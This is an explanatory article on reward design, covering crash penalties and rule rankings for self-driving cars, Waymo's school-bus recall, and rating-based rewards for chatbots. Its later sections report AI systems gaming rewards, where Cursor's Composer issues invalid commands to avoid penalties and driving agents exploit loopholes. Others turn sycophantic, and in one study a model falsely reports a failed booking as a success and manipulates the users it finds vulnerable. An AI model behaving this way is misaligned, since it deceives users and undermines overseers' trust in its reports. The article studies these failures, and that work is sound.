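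Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy penalty can leave a learner stuck not moving, but they see this as a problem for the training method. The true reward should describe the task, which doesn't change as the car improves. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value. In the 10 km example, driving breaks even with parking when the crash return is −100 × p/(1 − p), where p is the share of trips the car completes. The break-even crash return is −100 for a car that completes half its trips, −9,900 for one that completes 99%, and −999,900 for one that completes 99.99%. If the penalty stays slightly milder than this as it rises, driving always has a higher expected return than parking. Once the penalty reaches its true value, the best policy is the same as under the true reward. Knox and colleagues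 left testing this to later work.

### Progress, the law and the passenger

Designers who have chosen a crash penalty must still define the reward function's other terms. Knox and colleagues tried to write three of them, starting with progress, which looked easiest. Their candidate measure of progress was the share of the route covered in each step, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip.

They then imagined one service that always stops halfway and another that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 0.5, although the reviewers would much rather use the second for their own commutes. The same flaw helps explain the crash results, because a car that crashes halfway has already received half the reward for progress.

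Squaring the share of the route would give the two services different scores, 0.25 and 0.5. It would also give 0.81 to a car that always stops after nine tenths of the route, which is reasonable if the rest is a short walk but not if it is a motorway bridge. Knox and colleagues suspect that a passenger usually benefits least from a drop-off far from both ends of the trip. If so, the value of a drive should fall after departure and rise again near the destination. The value also depends on the errand, since a passenger going to a drug store for urgent medicine loses more by stopping short than one going for a snack. The car can't tell them apart unless the passenger explains the trip.

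An obvious way to score lawbreaking is by the legal penalty for each offence. But penalties include fines, time spent with the police and the courts, and sometimes prison, and there is no agreed way to convert these into a single unit. Ranking the rules by priority avoids the conversion. Penalties also leave out the harm an offence does to other people. If the designer adds that harm, the reward function may count some of it twice, because the collision term may already include it. The designer would also need the traffic laws of every region in a form that a program can apply.

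The third term was the passenger's experience. A driver who brakes late can frighten a passenger even though the car was never in danger, and a collision term doesn't measure that fear. Knox and colleagues considered measuring the experience with surveys, which are intrusive and rely on self-reports, and then by whether passengers use the service again. Repeat bookings are also a proxy, since a parent with no other way to get a child to school will book again after a frightening ride.

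Most designers use acceleration instead. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained driving agents in two simulators. For nuPlan, which is built from recorded drives, they based the comfort limits on human driving and allowed braking at up to 4.05 m/s². They had no human reference values for CARLA's simulated cars, so they chose limits loose enough for the agent to meet. These allowed braking at up to 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, which would throw a passenger hard against the seat belt. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting driving might be uncomfortable in a real car.

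### A price for every outcome

Since these terms come in different units, Knox and colleagues propose converting them all into money. The return of a drive would be the change in expected net profit, summed over everyone the drive affects. The designer would no longer need separate weights, because a minute saved, a litre of fuel and a dented door would each have a price.

Even the risk of death has an official price, which the US Department of Transportation set at $11.6 million per expected death for 2020. This figure, called the value of a statistical life, is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death. At this price, a shortcut that adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody is worth taking only if it saves more than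 $11.60 in time and fuel.

The prices then determine how much danger is acceptable. Suppose a 10 km trip is worth $20 more than it costs, and the only possible accident kills one person. Driving and staying parked score equally at one death per 580,000 trips, or 5.8 million km. If the trip is worth $40 more than it costs, the distance falls to 2.9 million km. A designer who accepts the official value of a life therefore still has to set the value of the trip, which matters just as much.

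Pricing outcomes in money also requires a complete list of the people affected. A taxi company's accounts could leave out the cyclist who has to brake, much as Boston's budget left out parents' after-school care. Willingness to pay rises with income, so if the designer prices minutes by what each passenger would pay to save them, a rich passenger's hurry justifies more risk to pedestrians than a poor passenger's does.

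### Tuning the weights by trial and error

In practice, designers usually set the weights by trial and error rather than deriving them from prices or crash rates. They guess a reward function, train an agent, watch how it drives, adjust the weights and train again. All eight research teams that described their reward design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way.

Serena Booth, Knox and co-authors studied the practice more generally in 2023. Knox reports that 92% of the 24 expert practitioners the team surveyed had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. The team also compared reward functions in a small simulated world where an agent needs food and water. They varied the learning context, which includes the algorithm, its settings and the task. A reward function that performed best in one context could be inferior in another. A designer who tunes the weights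 while watching only one algorithm may therefore choose weights that suit that algorithm but not others.

Jaeger and colleagues found a striking case of this in driving. They compared their own reward with that of Roach, an older agent whose reward adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and heading. They trained with each reward twice, changing how many recorded steps the algorithm used for each update, and measured the results with CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions:

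| Reward | 256 steps per update | 1,024 steps per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

A designer using the smaller setting would keep Roach's reward and discard CaRL's. With the larger one, the agent trained on Roach's reward got stuck on many routes, where it still collected points for position and heading while standing still. The setting has nothing to do with what counts as good driving, yet it would have determined which reward the designer kept.

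Knox and colleagues object to redefining a task just because it is hard for an algorithm to learn, but they accept some tuning. Designers may adjust a shaping reward if they keep it separate from the true reward. They may also change the true reward when an agent's behaviour shows them something about what they want, as the folding robot's buried collar did.

### GIGAFLOW and its successors

Recent agents drive far better than those in the 2021 review. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, a team at Apple, built a simulator called GIGAFLOW and trained one policy by self-play, in which copies of the same policy control all the traffic. The cars covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any data from human drivers. Each car's reward combines these terms:

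- reaching its goals
- avoiding collisions
- staying centred in the lane and aligned with it
- penalties for running red lights and stop signs
- penalties for exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk

The researchers assigned each car random weights rather than one fixed set and gave the policy those weights as input, so it learned a range of driving styles. Some cars are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. After training, a user can change the style by entering different weights, which postpones the choice of weights until the car is deployed.

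That choice varies between benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan ignores red lights but deducts points for hard braking. Their policy beat the best specialised systems on both benchmarks.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a similar system on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use it on a real car. Their main terms are:

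- 0.25 for each waypoint, with waypoints about 5 seconds apart at the speed limit
- −C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting a vehicle, where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random weight between 0 and 1
- up to −1 for crossing the line at a red light
- up to −0.01 for every tenth of a second with acceleration above 3 m/s²

Smaller terms reward moving and keeping to the lane. Some of the random combinations are meant to produce reckless drivers, so that the others learn to cope with them. If C is 0.1 and the acceleration penalty is at its maximum, hitting a car at 50 km/h incurs a total penalty of 0.24, while braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes three and a half seconds and incurs 0.35.

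For testing, Sisask and colleagues set every weight to its maximum, so C is 1. At 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, the waypoints are 50 metres apart. A crash deducts 2 points, which the car earns by passing eight waypoints, or driving 400 metres. If a parked car scores 0 and progress earns the same amount per kilometre throughout, the break-even distance per collision is the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. Here that is 2/5, or 0.4 km, ignoring the smaller terms and discounting.

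CaRL uses a different formula. Jaeger and colleagues wanted to avoid balancing many separate terms, so they reward only progress along the route and multiply it by penalty factors:

reward for a step = percentage of the route completed × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Each factor is 1 when the car drives properly. The speeding factor falls from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. Driving in an oncoming lane sets its factor to 0, and a predicted collision within a second halves the reward for a while. The car can earn the reward for each stretch of road only once, so it can't recover later what it loses by speeding. A collision or a red-light violation ends the attempt and subtracts T = 1. Leaving the road or standing still for more than 90 seconds also ends the attempt, but with T = 0.

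The finite total prevents a loophole found in Roach's reward. Roach rewarded a car for matching the desired speed, which is zero at a red light, so some agents learned to wait through the green light for the next red. After more training they usually drove on, but still slowed as they approached green lights.

CaRL's reward still fails the test from 2021, which the table applies to both systems. For nuPlan, where scenes last a fixed 15 seconds, Jaeger and colleagues added a bonus for every moment without a serious infraction, worth 60 of the 100 available points. The calculation assumes that the car would otherwise incur no penalties.

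| Reward and trip | Crash halfway | Stationary | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL, 1 km in CARLA | 49 | 0 | 100 |
| CaRL, 15 seconds in nuPlan | 49.6 | 60 | 100 |
| Sisask and colleagues, 400 m | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sisask and colleagues, 1 km | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |

In CARLA, CaRL's penalty for a crash equals the reward for driving 10 metres, so a car that crashes once every 10 metres scores the same as one that stays parked. The nuPlan version ranks the outcomes correctly, but driving still matches parking when only 21% of trips succeed, or roughly one success for every four crashes. The researchers added the bonus for another reason: a car that had finished its route early had no reward left to lose, and agents drove aggressively to make quick progress.

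The last two rows use the same weights, but the reward passes the parked-car test on the shorter trip and fails it on the longer one. By the middle of a 1 km trip, the car has collected more reward than the penalty for a crash would take away. The test result therefore depends on the trip length, while the break-even distance stays at 0.4 km.

Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that a beginner would not lose points by starting to drive, which is the reason Knox and colleagues' critics give. They instead deter crashes by making the car forfeit the reward for the rest of the route. This works well early in the trip but badly near the end. A car that crashes loses 91 points after a tenth of the route, 11 after nine tenths and 2 after 99%. On a drive to school, the penalty would therefore be smallest just outside the school. Discounting weakens the deterrent further during training, since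 a reward ten seconds away counts for only 37% of its value.

The trained agents still crash far less often than their break-even distances would allow. In CARLA, CaRL collided with vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach. GIGAFLOW's policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, though in a simulation where the researchers had reduced the noise and set every car to put safety first. The break-even distance compares driving only with staying parked, but a car that crashes also loses the reward it would have earned by continuing to drive carefully. Training therefore favours care wherever driving carefully takes little extra time. The size of the penalty matters most when driving safely is slow, such as when a car has to wait for a gap in traffic or creep past a row of parked vans. A low penalty then favours the hurried policy, as it did for the school car.

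Weights also can't make up for a missing term. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that agents trained to maximise reward in self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with human drivers. It therefore adds a reward for human-like behaviour, derived from a model trained for that purpose. An earlier method kept its agents close to recorded human driving, but *TerraZero* (2026) objects that this prevents them from freely exploring anything better. The choice of terms can also affect other systems. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a GIGAFLOW policy teaches a camera-based driver, so the teacher's reward influences how the student drives.

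Sisask and colleagues found both a loophole and a missing term when they tested their agents in the CARLA simulator. In about 84% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. CARLA counts this as a violation, but their reward did not. In the other 16%, the agents exploited the way CARLA represents a traffic light, as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. They had learned to steer around the line through the oncoming lane.

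The reward had no penalty for running stop signs, because the map of Tartu stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line and the researchers did not want the car to halt at every yield sign. They watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% the car had nobody to give way to, in 24% it stopped for another vehicle but before or after the line, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The law requires a stop in all of these cases, but nothing in the reward favored stopping at an empty junction.

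## Safe driving as rules

A weighted sum sets how much every outcome, including a collision, counts against the others. A designer who does not want to set that trade-off for collisions can instead state what the car must never do, or rank the requirements so that meeting lower ones never makes up for failing a higher one.

### A formula for keeping your distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out rules for safe driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. The model starts from the observation that no car can guarantee it will avoid every collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop the cars around it from driving into it, and the only sure way to avoid that risk is not to drive. RSS therefore requires only that the car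 never cause a collision and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

The legal idea behind this is the duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm somebody. The researchers turned it into five rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if someone else fails to give it.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
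5. If you can avoid a collision without causing another, do so.

"Recklessly" and "careful" are as vague as "neatly folded", so most of the paper replaces such words with formulas. For the first rule, the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_rear) − v_f² / (2 b_front), or 0 if this is negative.

The quantities are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
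- ρ, the time the rear car needs to respond
- a, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_rear, the least the rear car will brake once it has responded
- b_front, the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car

The first three terms add up to the worst-case distance the rear car covers before it stops. The last term is the distance the front car covers while braking at b_front.

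Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and b_rear = 4 m/s². The rear car then needs 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 = 65.4 metres to stop. If the front car never brakes harder than 5 m/s², it needs at least 40 metres, so the safe gap is 25.4 metres. If it might brake at 8 m/s², it could stop in 25 metres, and the safe gap is 40.4 metres. A car following at 30 metres is therefore safe under the first assumption, but under the second it is in a "dangerous situation", as RSS defines it, and has to brake.

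Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high value of b_front makes it less likely that a real driver will brake harder than the model allows, but also makes the car drive more timidly. If the value is infinite, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which in the example means a gap of 65.4 metres. They argue that regulators should set such values because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

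The rear car's own braking matters just as much. If it commits to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap under the stricter assumption falls from 40.4 metres to 22. But that braking is harder on the passengers, and well above the comfort limit of 4.05 m/s² that Jaeger and colleagues took from human driving.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car has its response time to react and must then brake at b_rear or harder until the gap is safe again. The researchers prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, if the assumptions hold. They wanted a proof because they considered road tests too slow. To show statistically that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software.

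### Safe and blameless

RSS also defines who is to blame for a collision. Two cars can collide only if the gaps between them along and across the road have both become unsafe. From that moment each car has a prescribed response, and a car that fails to make it is responsible. This is usually the rear car. But a car that drifts sideways into a gap that is too small and keeps drifting is to blame even if the other car hits it from behind. The other car must still brake or swerve if it can do so without hitting somebody else.

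A car can be blameless under RSS without driving as safely as a parent would want. Suppose a child is waiting at a red light at a crossing while a car approaches on green. The car has priority, so it can keep to its normal speed. It must brake if the child steps out while it still has room to stop, but it is not responsible if the child steps out too late and is hit. A parent would probably want the car to slow down outside a school at 8:20 whatever the lights show. RSS could require this, since its priorities depend on the type of road and pedestrians come first on residential streets, but somebody would have to decide that the road outside a school counts as residential.

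*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, but the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts. It also objects that the original RSS rules are not written in formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers the second objection. It formalises the rules for driving in a lane and uses a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that they prevent collisions. The proof does not establish how hard people actually brake, such as whether drivers in Louisville brake at 5 m/s² or 8 m/s².

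RSS also gives a car no reason to move, because a parked car obeys all five rules. It works as a filter on a planner that has a separate objective. The Mobileye researchers combine it with a function that scores manoeuvres such as overtaking and can be trained with reinforcement learning. The designer still has to weigh progress against comfort, but only among the actions that the rules allow. The guarantee covers the car's decisions but not errors in perception, so if the sensors miss a car, the formula calculates the safe distance to a different one.

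### Ranking the duties

A list of prohibitions does not help when the rules conflict and every available action breaks one. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) designed a method for these cases at the self-driving company nuTonomy, described in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a score, which is 0 if the outcome complies and increases with the severity of the violation.

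How a rule scores violations affects what a car does after breaking it. If a speed-limit rule gives 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above it, slowing down again doesn't improve the score of a car that had to exceed the limit for a moment. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest counting the time spent above the limit, possibly multiplied by the excess speed. For a collision with a person, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body, so that a car that can't avoid the collision still brakes.

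Under the rulebook, outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does.

Suppose a car catches up with a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line and no oncoming traffic. The designer wants cars to leave cyclists 1.5 metres of room.

| Option | Held up | Room missing | Line crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
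| Stay behind the cyclist | Yes | 0 | No |
| Pass within the lane, 0.9 m away | No | 0.6 m | No |
| Cross the line and pass 1.5 m away | No | 0 | Yes |

If avoiding delay ranks highest of the three rules, the car crosses the line when the cyclist's room ranks second and squeezes past the cyclist when the line ranks second. If avoiding delay ranks last, the car follows the cyclist for as long as the line is solid. All three rulebooks contain the same rules in a different order, and all could rank a ban on collisions above them.

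The designer may also rank avoiding delay above both staying within the line and giving the cyclist room, without ranking those two against each other. Staying behind the cyclist is then the worst option, and the rulebook allows either way of passing. The order is partial because it leaves these two rules unranked. Censi and colleagues consider partial orders an advantage, because a regulator could fix the few priorities that matter most and leave the rest to manufacturers. But developers have to fill in the missing priorities before the car drives. When the researchers tried both orders with a stationary vehicle in place of the cyclist, the car crossed the lane boundary under one and stayed in its lane under the other.

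Real cars already make such choices. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit et al., 2026) describes a Waymo car that swerved almost into the oncoming lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Few people would object to the first ranking, but the second puts the passenger's comfort above staying on the correct side of the road.

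A ranking can also put the company's legal liability ahead of the passengers' safety. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one facing the wrong way in the car's own lane and the other in the opposite lane. It can't stop in time. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more distance to brake and it hits the other vehicle more slowly. If avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault takes priority, it stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues say that this second ranking captures the idea of RSS.

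The researchers do not think engineers should make this decision. They think only human safety has an undisputed place, at the top, and that national or global regulation should set the other important priorities after public debate. That debate would be long, since they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals. NuTonomy's own cars used about 15 rules within a limited area.

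### When the first rule always wins

If the rules are ranked, the designer doesn't have to decide how many kilometres of progress are worth one crash. But the smallest difference on a higher rule then outweighs any difference on a lower one. If giving a cyclist room ranks above staying on the correct side of the line, a car will cross the line as readily to give the cyclist one more centimetre as to give a metre.

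Strict priority causes trouble when an agent learns from experience, because its estimates of outcomes are never exact. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) warns that the agent may prefer a negligible gain in clearance to substantial progress, and so never move. In that case the parked car ranks highest, whereas most of the weighted rewards in the 2021 review ranked it too low.

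Their remedy is to give each objective a tolerance. When two actions differ by less than the tolerance on one objective, the agent treats them as equal and compares them on the next. In the CARLA simulator, their agent reached its destination more often and had fewer collisions than comparable agents without the ranking. But by setting the tolerance, the designer again decides how much danger to accept for a little progress. Suppose, to simplify, that waiting at a junction carries a collision risk of 10 in a million and pulling out carries a risk of 11 in a million. The car pulls out if the tolerance is 2 in a million, but waits if it is 0.5 in a million.

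Other researchers turn the ranking back into weights. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) arranges safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules in a hierarchy based on rulebooks, then adds them up with larger weights for the higher levels. Such a sum can break the ranking if minor violations are counted repeatedly. *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for driving programs, includes an example with four rules weighted 8, 4, 1 and 1, where a collision carries the penalty of 8. Because each rule counts at most once per drive, the other three violations add up to at most 6 and can't outweigh a collision. If an agent instead lost 1 point for every step it spent too close to another car, nine such steps would be penalized more than a collision.

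People can also disagree about how to score a single rule. Chang and colleagues formalised 19 rules and tried more than one version of some of them. Their usual score for keeping clear of other vehicles is the worst shortfall during the drive, and an alternative adds up all the shortfalls. Suppose one car comes half a metre too close once, while another is 10 centimetres too close at ten separate moments. The second car does better on the worst shortfall (0.1 metres against 0.5), but the first does better on the total (0.5 metres against 1.0). Both scores formalise the same rule, "keep your distance from other vehicles". The researchers compared their rules and rankings with a public dataset of people's preferences between drives and found good agreement, which is more evidence than most reward functions have.

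*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (November 2026) describes a training method that gives no traffic rule priority over another. A program checks each action that the driving model proposes against a set of rules. Each rule scores 1 if the action satisfies it, −1 if the action violates it and 0 if the rule does not apply. The reward is the average over the rules that apply, plus a small bonus for the share satisfied, minus a penalty for departing from what an expert driver did. If five rules apply and the action breaks one, the average is 0.6 whichever rule it breaks. The penalty may help keep the model from breaking serious rules, since experts rarely break them.

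### Stopping for a school bus

Some traffic rules look exact. In Texas, a driver who approaches a stopped school bus with its signals on has to stop and remain stopped. The signals are large, red and easy to notice, so the only subtlety is in "remain". The safety researcher Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. After stopping at a post, a driver can go once the way is clear, but at a bus the driver has to wait until the sign folds away.

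On 22 September 2025, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came out of a side street in Atlanta and met a stopped school bus. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigation, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm. Schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 similar cases. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the car drove past while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

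A car could do this because the law is unclear, because it fails to recognise the signals, or because it recognises them but prioritises something else. The regulators' documents contain evidence on all three explanations.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks Waymo when it thinks a car may pass a stopped bus, whether this complies with each applicable law, and whether its cars behave differently in different places. The request covers cars that pass a bus at any stage, including when its stop arm has only begun to extend. A careful driver might be unsure whether to pass at that moment, but the documented cases do not depend on that uncertainty, since Waymo itself told the regulator that its cars had moved off when this was "not appropriate".

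Waymo's December 2025 filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains why its cars drove on while waiting for school buses. The cars are designed not to get in the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. The software sometimes determined that a waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved to clear the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. On 17 November, Waymo had finished installing new software meant to ensure that a car does not "prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying where it is.

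In rulebook terms, two sensible duties were ranked in the wrong order. The duty not to block buses predated the problem, which, according to the filing, appeared only with an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The new predictions led cars to determine that they were in the way when they should have stayed put. So the order had been wrong, or at least untested, for some time, and a change elsewhere in the software exposed it. The filing does not attribute the fault to a reward function or explain whether engineers wrote the priority or the system learned it.

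**Perception.** A case from Austin on 12 January 2026, after the update, had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs it from video. A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. A better ranking of the car's duties would not have helped, because the assistant's answer implied that it had no duty to wait.

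On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The inquiry will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the inquiry is not a finding against the company. The later incidents might come from the original fault, from mistaken answers like the one in January, or from something nobody has yet identified.

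Waymo replied that it had received no citation over a school bus since March 2026. It had said earlier that none of the incidents involved a collision. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company had also said the update made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. In early 2026, Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's cars broke the school-bus rule perhaps ten times as often as people do. Settling this requires knowing how many times the cars met a stopped bus, and NHTSA has asked Waymo for that figure for every vehicle. The human standard is not high, though, and five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January.

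Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers also turns a ban on passing stopped school buses into a question of how often cars pass them. The law forbids every such pass, even if other drivers do it more often. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure they would obey the law. Waymo declined, according to Koopman. Whatever the software was designed to prioritize, people at Waymo chose to put the service ahead of guaranteed compliance.

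The citations in Waymo's reply are also a proxy. Austin's buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them, while reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing the car. Waymo's recall filing lists 12 citations for the fault, but none was issued for the first case it describes, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Waymo found that case through its own monitoring.

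## Happy customers measured by ratings

The law defines when a driver has to stop for a school bus, but there is no comparable rule for what makes a customer happy. Companies usually ask customers for a rating or watch what they do next. Some now also use the results as a reward when they train chatbots, and training then optimizes the chatbot for whatever the ratings actually measure.

### A thumbs-up, a score and a second purchase

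Suppose a father asks a shop's chatbot whether a child's car seat will fit his car. The chatbot says yes, he buys the seat, and it doesn't fit.

A thumbs-up records the customer's reaction to a single reply. He gives it when he reads the good news, days before he tries to install the seat. A satisfaction score, often from 1 to 5, usually covers the whole conversation or purchase. It also depends on what the customer expected, so two customers who get identical service may give different scores. If the survey arrives the next morning, he may well give a 5 with the seat still in its box.

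Customers have time to discover a mistake before they buy again, and the shop can observe repeat purchases without asking anyone. But like the parent who books another ride after a frightening one, the father may have nowhere else to go, or he may return only to spend the voucher he got for the seat that didn't fit. A father who bought the right seat may not need another for years. Surveys can also distort this measure. *The Impact of Survey Participation on Subsequent Customer Behavior* concludes that taking part in a company's satisfaction survey changes what customers buy afterwards.

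A chatbot that told the customer the truth would have served him better, but it might have received no thumbs-up, scored lower and lost the sale.

### Who answers, and when

Suppose that 600 of a shop's 1,000 customers would give a 5 and 400 would give a 2. The mean is

(600 × 5 + 400 × 2) / 1,000 = 3.8.

If the shop never asks half of the unhappy customers, the mean becomes

(600 × 5 + 200 × 2) / 800 = 4.25,

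although nobody was served better. To reach 4.25 by improving its service, the shop would have to turn 150 of the 400 unhappy customers into people who give a 5.

The same thing can happen when the shop asks everyone. If 20% of the happy customers answer but only 10% of the unhappy ones do, the shop receives 120 fives and 40 twos, and the mean is again 4.25. If 20% of both groups answer the following month, the mean drops to 3.8, and a manager may try to explain a decline in satisfaction that never happened. Joe Hopper, who runs a market research firm, advises analysts who see such a shift to ask whether one group has become more willing to answer. *A demonstration of the impact of response bias* (2002) looked for this effect in patients' ratings of their doctors and used simulated data to show how it can change the interpretation of the results. The mean is distorted when the two groups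 respond at different rates, and the shop can't detect that difference from the ratings it receives. Low response rates don't distort the mean if they are equal, since a tenth of each group would still average 3.8.

An agent rewarded with the mean rating can raise it, for example, by ending a chat with an angry customer before the survey appears. Rewarding the total number of stars would remove this incentive, because leaving out 200 two-star ratings lowers the total from 3,800 to 3,400. But the total also rises with every extra customer, however badly the agent serves them.

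Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had a problem similar to the missing survey when it trained its coding model, Composer, on users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command. Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

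The timing of a rating can matter as much as the choice of raters. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements and personal decisions. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users gave a thumbs-up to an above-average share of the rated conversations with moderate or severe risk. For some of these harms, the share was below average once users had acted on what Claude told them. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

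### Pleasant answers and good ones

Even a customer who answers honestly and late may be unable to tell good advice from agreeable advice. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they don't deserve it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Half of the chatbots took the user's side, and the others disapproved of what the user had done.

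People whose chatbot took their side rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also about 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". But the study had no neutral chatbot, so part of the gap in ratings may come from people's dislike of being criticized.

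In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, whereas those who chose the challenging chatbot more often cited objective advice. In a separate experiment, people rated a flattering chatbot well above a neutral one for emotional support but not significantly higher for information. So people can partly separate comfort from advice when a survey asks about each. A single question about satisfaction combines the two, so a chatbot trained on the answers can raise its score by being more comforting without giving better advice.

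Sometimes a person wants comfort, and then a high rating for it is correct. But comfort may have downsides that ratings of the chatbot would not capture. In a three-week experiment, Ibrahim's team found that users of the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contacts than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

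*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot is trained directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, then repeated the cycle with the new model.

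They chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | What raised the simulated user's rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to indulge a harmful habit | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the failure | Hearing no mention of an error | To report success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
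| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well except in a few conversations of the third kind. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

Since most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, the researchers then made only some of the users in the first setting manipulable. Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could do this even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible.

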